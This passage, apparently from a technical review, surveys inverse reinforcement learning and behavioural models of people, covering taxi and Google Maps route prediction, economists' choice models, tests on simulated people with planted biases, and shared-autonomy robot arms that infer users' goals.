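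Most of the gain came from learning what the drivers cared about. Replacing the fastest route with the best route under the Boltzmann-rational model's weights raised the share of distance matched by 5.4 percentage points, and changing the behavioural model to maximum entropy added only about one more. The difference between the two models was statistically significant, and it was larger in the probabilities. On average, the maximum entropy model made the routes that drivers took almost three times as probable as the Boltzmann-rational model did. Part of that advantage may arise because Ziebart and colleagues spread the maximum entropy probabilities over only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

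The study cannot distinguish the path formula from the causal model of 2010, because on a road map the two are identical. A turn always leads to the same road, so with no discounting, the causal model gives each turn a probability of exp(r + V(next road) − V(this road)). When one multiplies these probabilities along a route, each V cancels against the next. The soft value at the destination is 0, which leaves

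P(route) = exp(total reward − V(start))

This is the path formula. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, the shared stretch has a soft value log 2 higher than the separate road. The driver takes it two thirds of the time and then chooses each branch equally often, so each route has a probability of one third. With a drawbridge, the terms no longer cancel, because the driver's choice depends on the average V of the possible next states, while the trip continues from only one of them. Traffic makes real roads uncertain too, but the taxi study treated each road's features as fixed, so it provides no evidence about how people respond to chance.

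### The same drivers with more context

Route preferences also depend on circumstances. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route was the favourite of more than eight students, and only six kept the same choice in all six conditions, which included rush hour and fresh snow. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred in any condition.

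For the taxi drivers, the researchers added the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports to the features, and gave each road segment its own penalty. They also trained on 80 percent of the trips instead of 20 percent. The predicted routes matched 82.6 percent of the distance, and 61 percent of routes matched over at least 90 percent of their length. The fastest route matched 72.5 percent of the distance, almost the same as before, so the new test trips were probably no easier. Because the features and the amount of training data changed together, it isn't clear which helped more.

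A rival method copied the turns that drivers had taken when heading for the same part of the city, and its predictions matched only 62.5 percent of the distance. It had too few examples of most journeys, whereas a cost learned for one kind of road applies to every destination. This comparison is good evidence that a reward is a useful summary of behaviour, because each destination posed a slightly different decision problem and a single set of costs could have failed to predict the routes to all of them. In a single environment, any behaviour can be fitted by some reward.

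Single turns were easier to predict. At 55,725 junctions where the driver had a real choice, the best method based on past turns predicted 86.2 percent of turns correctly. The maximum entropy model predicted 91.0 percent correctly without the contextual features and 93.2 percent with them.

Ziebart and colleagues also predicted where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. On a road map, the soft values cancel along part of a route as they do along the whole, so Bayes' rule becomes

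P(destination | trip so far) ∝ P(destination) × exp(V(B) − V(A))

where A is the start, B is the present position, and V is computed separately for each destination. A destination becomes more likely if the trip has brought the driver closer to it, as measured by soft value. After a tenth of the trip, the model's predictions were off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that assumed drivers take efficient routes. Predestination was slightly better at the 60 percent mark. After 90 percent of the trip, the errors were 3.3 and 3.7 km. Taxi drivers are a hard case, since they visit far more places than most people.

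### Errors that depend on earlier choices

The model assumes that errors are independent once the state is known. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, found that this assumption reduces accuracy. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted 89.9 percent of the taxi drivers' turns when each road segment had its own cost. They then added whether the driver had already used the road ahead and whether that road led to a junction the driver had already passed. This raised accuracy to 91.9 percent, slightly above the 91.0 percent of the maximum entropy model without that information. With a simpler set of road features, the same additions raised accuracy from 88.8 to 90.8 percent.

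In both behavioural models, a driver who has just left a road is as likely to turn back onto it as one who reached the junction another way. Real drivers presumably seldom double back, which would explain why such simple facts helped. Including recent roads in the state would preserve the assumption of independent errors, but the number of states grows quickly, from about 316,000 with only the last road segment to 23 million with the last five.

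Ratliff and colleagues found a similar dependence in people walking through an office. They tracked the walkers with a laser, divided the floor into 15-centimetre squares, fitted a Boltzmann-rational model to 20 paths and tested it on 20 others. A model based only on a walker's current square has no information about which way they were moving. When the researchers added features for the angles between successive movements, the model gave the test paths substantially higher probabilities. The size of the improvement may differ elsewhere, since the study used so few paths from one office, but some improvement is unsurprising because walkers tend to keep moving in the same direction.

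A robot can use such predictions to keep out of people's way. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) fitted a maximum entropy model to people's movements and used it to plan robot paths that balance the robot's travel time against the disruption to pedestrians. The model assigns weights to features of the surroundings instead of particular locations, so it can make predictions after someone moves the furniture, or in a different building. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) brought this work together with the taxi study, using weeks of indoor movement data.

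### Pointing, reaching and daily routines

Some computer interfaces estimate which target the user is heading for and make it easier to click. Simple estimates often fail when many targets are close together. *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012) addresses this by treating past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem, and reports more accurate predictions of the intended target.

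A cursor can move by any amount in any direction, so one cannot list its states and actions. The version of the causal model for such movements assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus random noise:

s′ = As + Ba + noise

The penalty is a quadratic function of the state and action, plus a quadratic term for finishing away from the target. The soft value is then also quadratic, so exp(Q) is a bell curve over actions. Under this model, the person's movements scatter around the best one, and large deviations are rare.

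In this version, the causal model's predicted actions don't depend on how large the noise is. Noise with a fixed spread lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities. Accurate predictions of pointing are therefore weak evidence that people weigh risks as the causal model assumes.

Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, applied this version to people reaching for objects. They chose weights that make the true goal probable given the first part of a movement, whereas the usual method chooses weights that make the recorded movements probable given their goals. Their gradient is the usual difference between observed and predicted features for the true goal, minus the average of that difference over all possible goals. Whatever is common to movements towards every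 object cancels out, so training focuses on what distinguishes one goal from another.

With the new weights, the model gave the true goal as high a probability halfway through a reach as the usual method did after about 70 percent of it. However, the search for these weights can get stuck at a local optimum. Gaurav and Ziebart suggest starting from the usual weights, so that the fit to the training goals can only improve.

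If the model were exactly right and data were unlimited, the usual weights would give the correct probabilities for goals. Gaurav and Ziebart attribute the shortfall to estimating the model from limited data, but a wrong behavioural model could also cause it. In either case, the best weights for predicting movements differed from the best weights for predicting goals, which makes it harder to interpret either set as a measurement of what people care about.

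Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, modelled a much broader kind of behaviour, using one-day diaries from 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. The model predicted the sequence of activities in a day, with each activity assigned to one of 18 broad classes. The measure was the number of bits needed to record a day, and better predictions need fewer bits. Guessing uniformly among the classes took 1,200.9 bits, which corresponds to 288 five-minute steps. A simple model that predicted each activity from the previous one took 122.6 bits, and the maximum entropy model took 118.3.

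This is only a small improvement. It may come from the time of day and facts such as age and gender, which the maximum entropy model used and the simpler model lacked, rather than from treating people as pursuing goals. Ziebart and colleagues called the results preliminary and pointed out a problem with durations. If someone has the same chance of stopping an activity at every step, short durations are always the most common, but people who brush their teeth for about 90 seconds rarely stop after five seconds.

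### Google Maps

The largest test on human data, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used a map with 200 million states, compared with about 300,000 in the Pittsburgh taxi study. A team at Google trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million. As in the taxi study, the outcome of every turn was certain and there was no discounting, so the path formula and the causal model coincide.

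The reported 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality is a relative increase in how often the predicted route exactly matched the one someone took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 percent under Google's hand-tuned route costs to 49.6 percent. For two-wheelers, in the cities with data, they rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent. A prediction that differs by one street does not count as a match. The average overlap between predicted and actual driving routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 percent.

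The team also compared behavioural models in nine cities. These are the best results for each, as percentages of routes matched exactly:

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned costs | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin (assumes optimal choice) | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Hybrid | 50.3% | 55.6% |

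Google's worldwide model used a hybrid of the maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational models. The hybrid starts with the value of the best route from every road to the destination, then applies the soft recursion a fixed number of times, H. With H = 1 it is the Boltzmann-rational model, and as H grows it approaches maximum entropy. It performed best with H = 10, which also made training 70 percent faster than under maximum entropy. The team suggested that people may consider many routes for the next part of a trip and approximate the rest.

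That is a reasonable idea, but the hybrid led the next-best model by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the study used an unusually lenient significance threshold of p < 0.122. The Boltzmann-rational model did better than maximum entropy for two-wheelers. This result and the grid experiment by Bobu and colleagues, in which similar paths seemed to count as one option, make maximum entropy's advantage among taxi drivers look less general.

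The form of the reward mattered far more. Under maximum entropy, replacing a weighted sum of road features with a neural network plus a separate parameter for every road segment raised exact matches for driving from 45.2 to 50.1 percent. But many of the segment parameters may have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate that was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error but could be mistaken for a preference among drivers.

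The trips also came from people using Google's navigation. They were presumably following directions for much of the way, so their routes partly reflect the app's recommendations. The team removed noisy and poor routes but acknowledged that the model would still learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. Models trained in one region predicted less well in others, which the team attributed to local preferences.

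### After a change of policy

Economists fit models of choice mainly to predict what people will do when the rules change, which is harder than predicting new trips on familiar roads.

The standard early example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust had about ten years of monthly records of bus mileage and engine replacements. Each month, Zurcher could keep an engine, at a running cost that rose with its mileage, or pay to replace it. With Rust's taste shocks, Zurcher's choices follow the same logit formula as in the maximum causal entropy model. A bus's mileage next month is uncertain, so the causal and path models differ here, unlike in the taxi study. Rust used the estimated costs to predict how demand for new engines would change with their price. He could not have done this from records of past replacements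 alone, because the price had varied too little.

The Danish study of car taxes follows the same plan on a national scale. Rawat and Rust report its conclusion that Denmark could make most citizens better off, collect more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol. They compare such simulations to crash tests, but a crash test uses a real car, whereas this was a forecast, and only a reform could show whether Danes would behave as predicted. Even then, car sales and tax receipts would test only the forecast of behaviour, not the claim that most people would be better off, which depends on the inferred reward being right.

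Economists have occasionally checked such a forecast against an experiment. In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a model of how Mexican parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated it using only data from before the start of a programme that paid families to keep children in school. The programme effects it predicted were similar to those measured in a randomised trial.

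Predicting the effects of a subsidy is stronger evidence than predicting more of the same behaviour, but those effects are relatively easy to predict. Children's wages already varied, so the data contained information on how parents weighed income against schooling. Like a motorway toll, a subsidy also mainly changes payoffs, so its effects can be predicted without knowing the full reward. A reform that changed which states actions lead to would be a harder test.

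### Why good predictions do not reveal the reward

None of these records includes the reward. Researchers can compare a predicted route with the one a driver took, but they can't check the inferred costs against the driver's true costs, which are unknown. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* aims to recommend good routes, but it explains that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess and tests predictions instead.

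A taxi driver who avoids a road may dislike it, not know about it, or expect passengers to complain, and the same inferred penalty fits all three cases. Telling him about the road and watching whether he starts to use it could reveal more, but a passive record of his driving doesn't include such an experiment.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using simulated people, whose rewards they choose themselves, but simulated behaviour may be a poor guide to real behaviour. In 2021 Manu Orsini and colleagues compared design choices for adversarial imitation, a set of methods that train a machine to behave like a demonstrator. They trained more than 500,000 agents, some on human demonstrations and others on demonstrations by software. They concluded that the artificial demonstrations were not a good substitute for human ones, and that a method tested only on artificial data may perform poorly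 on human data.

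## Tests on simulated people with known goals

Researchers can test an inference method on a simulated person whose reward they know. They write a program with a chosen reward and a chosen flaw, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and record what it does. They then give the method the record but not the reward, and measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that they could not do this with real people because nobody can choose which flaws a participant has. Asking participants what they want doesn't reveal their reward either, because the researcher would have to know which biases affect their answers.

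Some studies compare the inferred reward with the true one directly. Others give the inferred reward to a perfect planner and measure how much of the true reward it earns. The second test is easier to do well on, because many wrong rewards still lead to good plans.

### Helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

All three experiments in the 2010 paper used simulated behaviour. In one, Ziebart and colleagues took the best possible controller for a hovering helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps in a simulator with random disturbances. They fitted the maximum causal entropy model to these flights and, for comparison, used maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function that makes the recorded behaviour optimal. They then computed the best controller for each inferred cost function and scored its flights with the true cost function.

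The controller from maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller from the maximum causal entropy model always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This follows mathematically, because the fitted model matches the demonstrations' average squares and products of states, so both have the same expected cost under any quadratic function of those states. The model's actions form a bell curve around the best action. The controller always takes that best action, and removing the scatter can only lower a quadratic cost. The demonstrator's only flaw was random noise, which the model is best suited to handle.

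The other two experiments scored predictions rather than inferred rewards. In one, three players moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. A player's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Nobody could be caught, so play continued after players met. Ziebart and colleagues computed the players' optimal policies for several planning horizons, and at each step a player picked a horizon at random and followed the policy for it. Some of the resulting behaviour was elaborate. For example, one evader might help its pursuer corner a second, more desirable evader so that the pursuer would leave the first one alone.

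The researchers created six versions of the game, giving the players different preferences and abilities. For each version, they fitted the model to five runs of 40 steps and used it to predict a sixth. The players' randomness came from their changing horizons, so they did not follow the maximum causal entropy model exactly. Even so, the model consistently predicted better than the older path formula, which exaggerates how much control the players have.

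The last experiment used the mechanic with the car that will not start. Each test or repair had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. An ideal mechanic would keep the owner's costs down, a busy one would save time, and a dishonest one would maximise profit. Ziebart and colleagues fixed the mechanic's weights and computed the value of each action, assuming the mechanic acted optimally afterwards. They then added a Gaussian error to each value and had the mechanic take the action with the highest total. If the errors had followed a Gumbel distribution instead, the mechanic would have been exactly Boltzmann-rational.

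The maximum causal entropy model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on how often each action had occurred before, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon reached the lowest level that the mechanic's randomness allowed. But the other model was a weak comparison because it ignored the mechanic's reasons. The experiment also doesn't show whether a car owner could use the fitted weights to tell if the mechanic is honest.

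### Flaws that help and flaws that hurt

Chan and colleagues simulated people with a wider range of flaws. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time, which gave eight kinds of flawed person.

| Flaw | How the simulated person differs from a perfect planner |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Takes actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value) |
| Illusion of control | Raises the probability of each outcome to a power n, then rescales |
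| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the probability of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger rewards, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the single best moment instead of the total |
| Heavy discounting | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Short horizon | Ignores rewards more than h steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

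Like the person who valued a room with one good exit and one bad exit at 0.73, the noisy person in this study expects her later choices to be noisy too, but gets no bonus for randomness. She therefore fits neither the strict definition of Boltzmann rationality nor the maximum causal entropy model.

The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer applied Bayes' rule to a record of up to 30 steps. Its score was minus the log of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. Giving all 64 rewards equal probability would score 4.16.

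When the observer knew the person's flaw and its strength, it could often learn more about the reward from a flawed person than from a perfect planner. This was true at some strength for every flaw except prospect bias. With 30 steps, moderate optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noisy choice with β = 10. At n = 0.1, a person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, so this is closer to an illusion of having no control. Extreme strengths often made inference worse. At β = 0, for example, the person's choices reveal nothing about the reward.

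A flaw in a person's decision-making helps an observer infer their reward when it makes their behaviour depend more on that reward. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wanted to merge between two slower cars, and tested four weights for keeping up speed in the driver's reward. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The observer's score was 1.383, where lower is better and guessing scores 1.386. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and the observer's score improved to 0.690.

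These gains require the observer to know the flaw. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who always assumed the noisy-choice model with β = 10. The resulting loss was much larger than the differences between flaws, and could leave the observer worse off than if they had seen no behaviour. A roughly correct model avoided much of this loss. In many cases, observers who knew the type of flaw but not its strength, or who mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting or the reverse, did better than one who assumed noisy choice.

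### A short-sighted walker

An example from Chan and colleagues shows how the assumption of noisy choice goes wrong. A person walks on a small icy grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she sees only the nearer reward and walks to it. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearer reward was not much smaller than the other one.

A simplified version, in which the walk is a single choice with no slipping or discounting, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4. The observer knows only that each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, and starts by treating all 25 possible pairs as equally likely. The walker goes to the near reward.

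An observer who knows that she is short-sighted learns only that the near reward is probably not zero, assuming that she would go either way with equal probability if it were. This raises the probability of the true pair from 4 percent to 4.4 percent. An observer who assumes β = 10 expects her almost never to give up three units of reward, so the probability of the true pair falls below one in 100 trillion. That observer scores 32.5 on Chan and colleagues' measure, where higher is worse, compared with 3.2 for guessing.

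With β = 1 the score would be 5.6, and as β approaches 0 the score approaches that of guessing. Any positive β misleads the observer here, but a high β misleads it far more. Chan and colleagues did not fit β to each simulated person, so their comparison combines the harm from using the wrong type of model with the harm from overconfidence.

A short planning horizon can help an observer who knows about it to infer a person's goals. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a perfect planner walks to a far reward worth 4 whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1. A walker who planned five steps ahead went to the near reward only when it was worth more than zero, so an observer could tell the two cases apart from her route.

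### Whether a better model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the behavioural model, as their theorem predicts under strong assumptions. They measured both errors as in the theorem.

Hong and colleagues began with three grids in which a simulated person could travel past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer assumed the maximum causal entropy model, which they call Boltzmann-rational, and had to infer only the value of the goal. The simulated people followed the same model, but each had one flaw. Some underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too much and preferred the waypoint.

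The reward error rose with the model error in all three grids, and no small model error produced a large reward error. The divergence between the policies predicted the reward error better than the size of the flaw did, because the same misjudgement of the odds changed behaviour more in one grid than in another.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The assumed policy came from a reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus, so it approximated the maximum causal entropy model. One kind of simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways. Another represented a player who was still learning, which the researchers simulated by stopping its training early. The reward error again rose with the model error.

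Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the observer's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to the policy that imitated the players, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer to that policy.

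The human test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The last model in the series is the policy that generated the data, so the error should be small at that end. The experiment shows that the error did not jump suddenly along one path between two policies. It also pooled all 10 people into one average pilot.

In all of these tests, the observer had to infer only one number. That leaves little of the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's negative results, which arises when many rewards fit the same behaviour. The experiments therefore support Hong and colleagues' optimism for problems where the form of the reward is already known, but they don't test problems where the form is unknown.

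### Learning the flaw from data

An observer who doesn't know a person's flaw could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before it is due, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

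Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. To infer an unknown reward, they kept the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the person's.

Behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their way of planning, so Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans in the same way on every map. One version of their method also used 7,000 maps on which the person's reward was known. The other version had no known rewards. It started with a network trained to plan perfectly, which amounts to assuming that people are close to optimal, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Without that starting point, it earned only about 3 percent of the available reward.

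The tests simulated 12 people moving through grids with seven rewarded squares. Six made no random errors: a perfect planner, one with a short horizon, one overconfident and one underconfident about where moves would lead, and two hyperbolic discounters. One discounter did not foresee temptation and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the other foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the small reward. The remaining six were noisy versions of the same people and chose actions with probability proportional to exp(value), which made the noisy perfect planner Boltzmann-rational.

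The scores below are averages of Shah and colleagues' results, as percentages of the reward that a perfect planner could earn:

| Observer's model | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
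| Learned, with no known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact soft values | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the flaw worked better than assuming either standard model with the same kind of network. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccurate planning reduced performance more than learning the flaw improved it. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation with soft values earned 98.1 percent, about 10 points more than the better of the two learned versions.

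The full results are less discouraging, because the exact calculation did badly with noisy people. It used the same recursion as the maximum causal entropy model, but it scored almost the same on noisy people as the network trained on perfect choice, which suggests that its β was too high for them. An exact calculation with a suitable β might have done well in both groups, but the study didn't test one.

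Misjudging the noise lowered the score more than most of the planted biases did. When the observer assumed perfect choice, adding noise to the perfect planner lowered the score from 87.3 to 8.5 percent. When the observer correctly assumed noise, a short horizon made no difference to the score, overconfidence lowered it from 90.7 to 84.1 percent, and hyperbolic discounting lowered it to about 75 percent. These scores may overstate how accurate the inferred rewards are, though. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer can score nearly as well as possible on these grids by finding the best square and staying there, even if the rest of the inferred reward is wrong.

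Reliability can also vary from one choice to the next, so a single β may not be enough. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) examines this in one-step comparisons between answers, which developers use to train language models. In one test, each question had three biased responses and one unbiased one. Reward models with a fixed β scored about 2 percent on one dataset and 9 to 10 percent on another. Adjusting β for each question raised the scores to 67.6 and 49.2 percent.

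Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed the behavioural model. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person.

The method worked even when the demonstrated behaviour did not accomplish the task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down at a destination, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the destination. Policies trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

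This success depended on a large supply of known rewards. The standard set-up used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In another version of the pick-and-place test, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the share of the distance closed from 78 to 2 percent. The method also requires new people to behave like those in the training data. Researchers can easily meet both conditions in a simulator, but with real people they would need many tasks in which they already knew what each person wanted.

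### How planted flaws compare with real ones

Researchers tend to give simulated people flaws that they can write as a small change to the Bellman equation. Shah and colleagues wanted to include the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easier to recall, but found that it depended too much on context to transfer to a grid, so they used general overconfidence and underconfidence instead. Each simulated person usually has one flaw of constant strength, sometimes with noise, whereas real people have several at once. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the same person probably has different biases in different tasks.

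In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built on a theory that people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, leaving out objects that don't seem worth the attention. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice. On a small road grid, ice made the car slip sideways 40 percent of the time, hitting a traffic cone lost 10 points, and hitting a parked car lost 100. At the start of each trip, the driver chose which objects to notice and then planned perfectly as if the others were not there.

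Banerjee and colleagues gave an ordinary inverse method 100 of this driver's trips, along with the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. The method could adjust β, the rate of random actions, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. Even its best fit was poor. The original driver used two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

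A less restricted reward might have fitted better, since an unrestricted one can reproduce any policy that gives every action nonzero probability. But it would have represented the driver's inattention as a preference for ice. A car acting on that reward would seek out ice, whereas the driver would presumably have preferred a warning.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and, with the right model, could recover many of the biases they had planted. They estimated how strongly each driver tended to notice or ignore ice, cones and parked cars. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers with a bias against noticing them usually paid attention, so the bias seldom showed in their driving. The method also worked in a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, where about 12 minutes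 of driving per simulated person was enough.

These tests used only simulated drivers and assumed that the driver's reward was known. Experiments on people support the theory behind the flaw, but Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested their inference method on human behaviour. Lunar Lander allows a more direct comparison between people and a planted flaw, because human players' trouble with gravity resembled the false beliefs about motion that Hong and colleagues had given their simulated pilots. However, this result came from only 10 players of one game.

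## Tests with people and an AI acting together

Simulated people are useful for checking an inferred reward, but a robot or assistant has to work with real people. Several groups have built a behavioural model into a machine that shares a task with a person and measured whether the pair did better than without the model. Better results do not prove that the machine inferred the right goal, because some actions help whatever the person wants, and people can compensate for a machine's wrong guess.

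### Sharing control of a robot arm

People who cannot use their arms can steer a robot arm with a joystick. This is slow because a joystick moves in fewer directions than the arm, so it helps if the robot can infer what the user is reaching for. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used the maximum entropy model for this. After every joystick movement, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is reaching for each object on the table.

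The calculation uses only the user's own movements as evidence. If it also used the robot arm's movements, a slightly higher probability for the cup would make the arm move towards the cup, and that movement would raise the probability further without any input from the user.

Earlier systems usually predicted a single goal and then helped with it. Javdani and colleagues instead had the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

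cost(action) = Σ P(goal) × cost(action, goal)

Suppose a cup and a block stand near each other on the far side of the table. If the arm moves straight ahead, it will need 4 more seconds to reach either. If it turns towards the cup, it will need 3 more seconds if the user wants the cup and 7 if she wants the block. If both goals are equally likely, going straight averages 4 seconds and turning averages 5, so the arm goes straight. It turns only when the probability that she wants the cup exceeds 75 percent. The method is an approximation, because it computes these times as if the robot will learn the true goal one step later. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants.

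Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used the arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried this method and an older one, which blends the user's input with movement towards the most likely object and helps more as the hand gets closer to a target. With the new method they were significantly faster and moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control, and one participant disliked the feeling that the new method "has a mind of its own". They tended to prefer blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), although with so few people this was not significantly different from neutral.

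*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, added a harder task. Able-bodied volunteers used a commercial assistive arm to line up a fork with one of three bites of food. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed data from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of the two methods, another five with no help, and five more in which the robot chose a bite and did everything itself.

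The new method was significantly faster than blending or steering without help. Users also picked up the bite they wanted more often with it, though the advantage over blending only just reached significance. Blending was no faster than no help. It assisted for only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to begin. By then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Waiting for more evidence during that part would not have helped much, because the turn is the same for every bite and the robot could not use it to infer which one the user wanted.

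This time users ranked the new method above blending. The robot was fastest when it worked alone, but users felt least in control of it then, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Except when the robot worked alone, users said aloud which bite they wanted before each attempt, so the researchers could check whether they got it. This is better evidence than speed, but success depends on the user's steering as well as the robot's inference. The robot also had only three bites to choose between. When its camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot against the user's steering, because the correct position was not among the goals it considered.

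These studies are also a weak test of the maximum entropy model. In the grasping study, both methods used the same model to predict the user's goal, so the comparison shows the benefit of acting on an uncertain prediction but doesn't test this model against others. The researchers wrote the user's cost function by hand and, to save computation, replaced the soft values with ordinary ones.

In a third study, 28 people wrapped gifts with a two-armed robot, and the researchers excluded two who had not followed the instructions. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes, and the robot had to stamp every box while keeping away from the one the person was using. People spent less time waiting and less time in collision when the robot kept updating its prediction than when it committed to predicting one box once that box's probability reached 50 percent. Results for total time were mixed,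 because the robot that committed early could use a faster motion planner.

All three studies assume that people ignore the robot's help when they decide what to do. But some participants in the grasping study clearly relied on it, letting the arm move mostly on its own and touching the joystick only to correct it. When such a user does nothing, she may be signalling that the arm is going the right way, but the method leaves its probabilities unchanged when there is no input. A robot that modelled how users adapt to its help could learn from her inaction, as the robot did in Malik and colleagues' cooking game.

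Users also have trouble knowing what the robot has inferred. If a cup stands near a box of tissues, an arm moving towards the tissues may seem to be going for the cup, so the user keeps steering in case it is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot prefer movements that give away its guess. It scores each movement a by

log π(a | inferred goal) − log π(a | most easily confused goal)

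and adds this, with some weight, to a measure of progress towards the goal. Here π is the noisy-choice model that the robot already uses to interpret the user, so the robot moves in a way that would be revealing if a person did it. Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 real people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 using a physical arm. Compared with standard assistance, people understood the robot's guess better and put in less effort. The guess itself is no more accurate, but a user who can see it can correct it sooner.

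### Learning a partner's habits

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates a limitation of the maximum causal entropy model with the example of a person who walks to work every day by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A on each of the first four days. Most people would expect her to take route A again on the fifth. When the reward is known, the model still predicts route B with high confidence, because it treats her errors as independent, so her past choices don't change its prediction.

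An observer free to change the reward could conclude that she likes route A. That would correct the forecast, but the observer would be wrong about her goal if she takes route A only out of habit.

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to suppose that a person settles on a whole policy and keeps to it. Better policies are more likely:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

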